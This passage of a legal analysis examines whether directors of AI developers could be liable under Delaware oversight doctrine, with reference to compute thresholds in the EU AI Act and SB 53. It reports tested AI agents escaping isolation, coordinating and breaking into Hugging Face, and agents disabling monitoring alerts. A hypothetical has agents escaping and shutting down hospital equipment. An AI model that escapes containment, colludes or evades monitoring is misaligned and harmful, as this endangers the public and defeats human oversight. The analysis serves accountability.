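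The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €40 billion in revenue could owe €1.2 billion. The *Massey* rule against profitable lawbreaking should cover a foreign law that binds the company, but no Delaware court has applied the rule to the AI Act.

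Voluntary standards don't count as positive law, but they can still matter when victims sue the company. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was held negligent because the boat had no working radio, even though going without one was common practice. A developer that ignores a sensible standard could likewise lose a negligence suit, but its directors would not have broken a binding rule.

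### Whether California's threshold still works

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, company co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that California's threshold could miss capable models if regulators relied on it alone.

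California's way of counting operations does not solve the problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figures already include this later training.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold and a commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the largest Claude models may exceed it. The gap concerns individual models. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train an older model and 6 × 10^25 to train a newer, more dangerous one. It would have to publish a framework because of the older model, but the framework wouldn't have to cover the newer one. If the newer model caused a disaster,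 shareholders might be unable to rely on SB 53, although the European presumption would apply to both models.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

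### The case against liability

Boards at the leading developers already have much of what Blue Bell's board lacked. For example, a committee at OpenAI's charity can stop a release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes measurements of how well the company oversees its AI agents, and a plan to bring in outside evaluators to check safety practices and report incidents. If a board regularly receives such information, shareholders have almost no chance of showing that it had no reporting system, even if the company's safety work later proves inadequate.

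They would then have to show that the directors ignored a red flag, which became harder after the August 2026 ruling on Boeing's door plug. Zurn described the reports about Boeing's general operational risks as "yellow flags." She also began by presuming that directors who respond to a report of a legal risk act in good faith, even if the response fails. Board papers at an AI developer will contain many yellow flags, such as ambiguous test results and safeguards that some users can bypass.

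A release date also resembles the production targets that Zurn treated as business decisions. She contrasted Boeing with Massey Energy, whose chief executive allegedly dominated the board and knowingly defied mine safety laws. If a board hears about a model's dangers and still releases it in March instead of June because of competition, a court would probably see an ordinary business decision, as long as the release was lawful. SB 53 does not forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model if it has assessed and disclosed the risks.

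Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that called business risks "shades of gray" and legal risks "black and white." AI safety law is mostly gray so far, because honest experts can disagree about whether a risk was foreseeable, or whether a company tested as thoroughly as it promised in its framework. It would be very hard to argue that directors acted in bad faith if they relied on a lawyer's opinion that the company was complying, even if a court later decided the lawyer was wrong.

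For most possible AI disasters, these arguments against liability are stronger than the case for it, because they protect directors who were honest but unwise. They give much less protection to a board that knew of a clear violation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI said its system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

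To hold OpenAI's directors liable for the break-in itself, a shareholder would need to show that a warning reached them before July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16, and his allegations suggest where to look for one. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring (AFP, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*). A summary in The Straits Times quotes Bonta as calling the attack one of "80 known incidents" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

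These are allegations about the company, and its employees may have known things that its directors did not. Even if the attack was foreseeable, the company may only have been careless, which falls short of bad faith. Shareholders would have a much better claim if the board received papers that mentioned some of the earlier incidents.

The break-in is stronger evidence in a case about any later attack. OpenAI announced it on July 21, so its directors plainly know about it. OpenAI's own system also carried out the attack, whereas Marriott and SolarWinds were victims of outside hackers. In October, according to Boone, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A board that learned of both problems and did nothing would be at serious risk of liability if something similar happened again.

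But an OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. If these measures failed, a shareholder would still have to show that they were worse than a flawed effort. The spokesperson also said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. That makes it harder to infer bad faith at OpenAI, but it also means a rival's board that has discussed the incident can't later call such an attack unimaginable.

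Shareholders would also have to identify the law that OpenAI broke. Boone reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and deceiving the public, and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up profits. If the state wins, shareholders can point to both a violation and a loss. Until then, the directors could argue that they honestly believed the testing was lawful, because public nuisance is broad and courts have little experience applying it to AI.

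SB 53 may not help. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. But he acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so his statement doesn't show whether the law applied to OpenAI's models.

California's investigation and lawsuit would probably give a shareholder a credible basis for inspecting OpenAI's records. The most useful documents would be the briefings the board received before July on the company's agents. Emails about those briefings would be much harder to get because Delaware restricted inspections in 2025.

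### One disaster and two boards

Suppose a developer with nine directors promises, in a published framework that SB 53 makes binding, to test agents capable of cyberattacks only on isolated computers. In July some agents escape and shut down equipment at several hospitals. Sixty people die, and the company pays $5 billion to victims and regulators.

In one version, the board receives monthly safety reports and learns in March that the isolation sometimes fails. It approves $150 million for repairs, suspends tests of the most capable agents and follows the engineers' progress. The engineers miss one gap, and the agents escape through it.

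In the other version, the general counsel writes to the board in March that the company is running these agents on connected computers, which violates its framework and SB 53. A fix would take two months and delay a product that the company expects to bring in $400 million in profit. The directors vote to wait until September, and the minutes record the lost profit as their reason.

| Element | The board that paid for repairs | The board that waited |
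|---|---|---|
| Central risk | Yes | Yes |
| Violation of positive law | Arguable, because the promised isolation failed despite the repairs | Clear, and the company's own lawyer said so |
| Reporting system | Monthly reports | The lawyer's letter reached every director |
| Red flag | Weak, because managers were fixing the problem | Strong, because the warning was specific and concerned lawbreaking |
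| Bad faith | No evidence | The directors knowingly let the violation continue for profit |
| Connection with the harm | Close | Close, because a fix begun in March would have been finished in May |
| Asking the board to sue | Necessary, because the directors are probably impartial | Unnecessary if at least five directors who voted to wait are still on the board |
| Likely result | Dismissal | The suit proceeds and probably settles |

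The board that waited can't rely on the business judgment rule, because its members knowingly chose profit over compliance, as Massey's directors allegedly did. They also have a weaker defense than the Regions Bank directors, who could argue that the law on overdraft fees was unsettled. If the company were a public benefit corporation, its directors could weigh profit against the public interest, but that wouldn't allow them to break the law.

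The directors could avoid liability if the facts were slightly different. If an outside law firm had advised in April that the framework permitted connected computers, the directors could say that they honestly believed it did. If the agents had escaped in April, the fix would not have been ready, so most of the loss would have happened anyway. And if a customer had instead caused the disaster by using another model to make a weapon, the letter about computer isolation would have been irrelevant.

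Even a strong claim would recover little of the loss. Some courts might subtract the $400 million profit, which would leave a loss of $4.6 billion. If the company had $550 million of insurance for its directors, the amount available in the first Boeing case, the policy could cover about 12 percent of that loss. Nine directors are unlikely to be able to pay the rest. Any money recovered would go to the company, not to the hospitals' patients.

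### Damages after a catastrophe

The oversight duty covers harm to the public only if the company ends up paying for it. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could lose at most a tenth of that amount.

Insurance would cover far less than the damage from a catastrophe. Insurers paid $237.5 million in the first Boeing case, less than a quarter of the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. Nuclear power has a similar gap. Kierans and colleagues explain that a US law caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, though an accident could cause more harm than that.

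They also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. The same rule for AI would make a developer pay if criminals stole a poorly protected model and used it in an attack. This liability would increase the company's recoverable loss, but shareholders would still have to show that the directors acted in bad faith.

The threat of damages also has a limit, because a director can lose no more than everything they own, whether 60 people die or 60 million. After the worst catastrophes, there might be no company left to compensate and no court to hear the case.

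The duty can do more before anyone is hurt. Directors who know that a judge may read their minutes are less likely to vote for a delay like the one in the example, and their lawyers will advise against it. The Stanford post recommends giving the board a regular summary of how a self-improving system works, what the company logs, which changes need human approval, how the company would handle an incident, and whether it complies with SB 53. If the board asked for this summary, managers would have to gather the information.

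Under SB 53, warnings can also reach the board through employees. The law protects those who tell their employer or a regulator about dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If a chief executive keeps a test result off the board's agenda, an engineer can report it with some legal protection, and directors who receive the report can no longer say they didn't know about the result.

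Reports can also hide a problem. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that companies followed formal safety procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge." An AI developer's board could likewise receive fifty pages of reports a month without learning that the company is violating its own framework. After the Boeing ruling, those reports would help the directors more than the shareholders in a lawsuit.

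A board could reduce that danger by requiring the general counsel to sign a list of every known violation of the framework before each meeting. If the list contained a serious violation, the directors would have to deal with it. If the general counsel knowingly left one out, the company would have good evidence against the general counsel.
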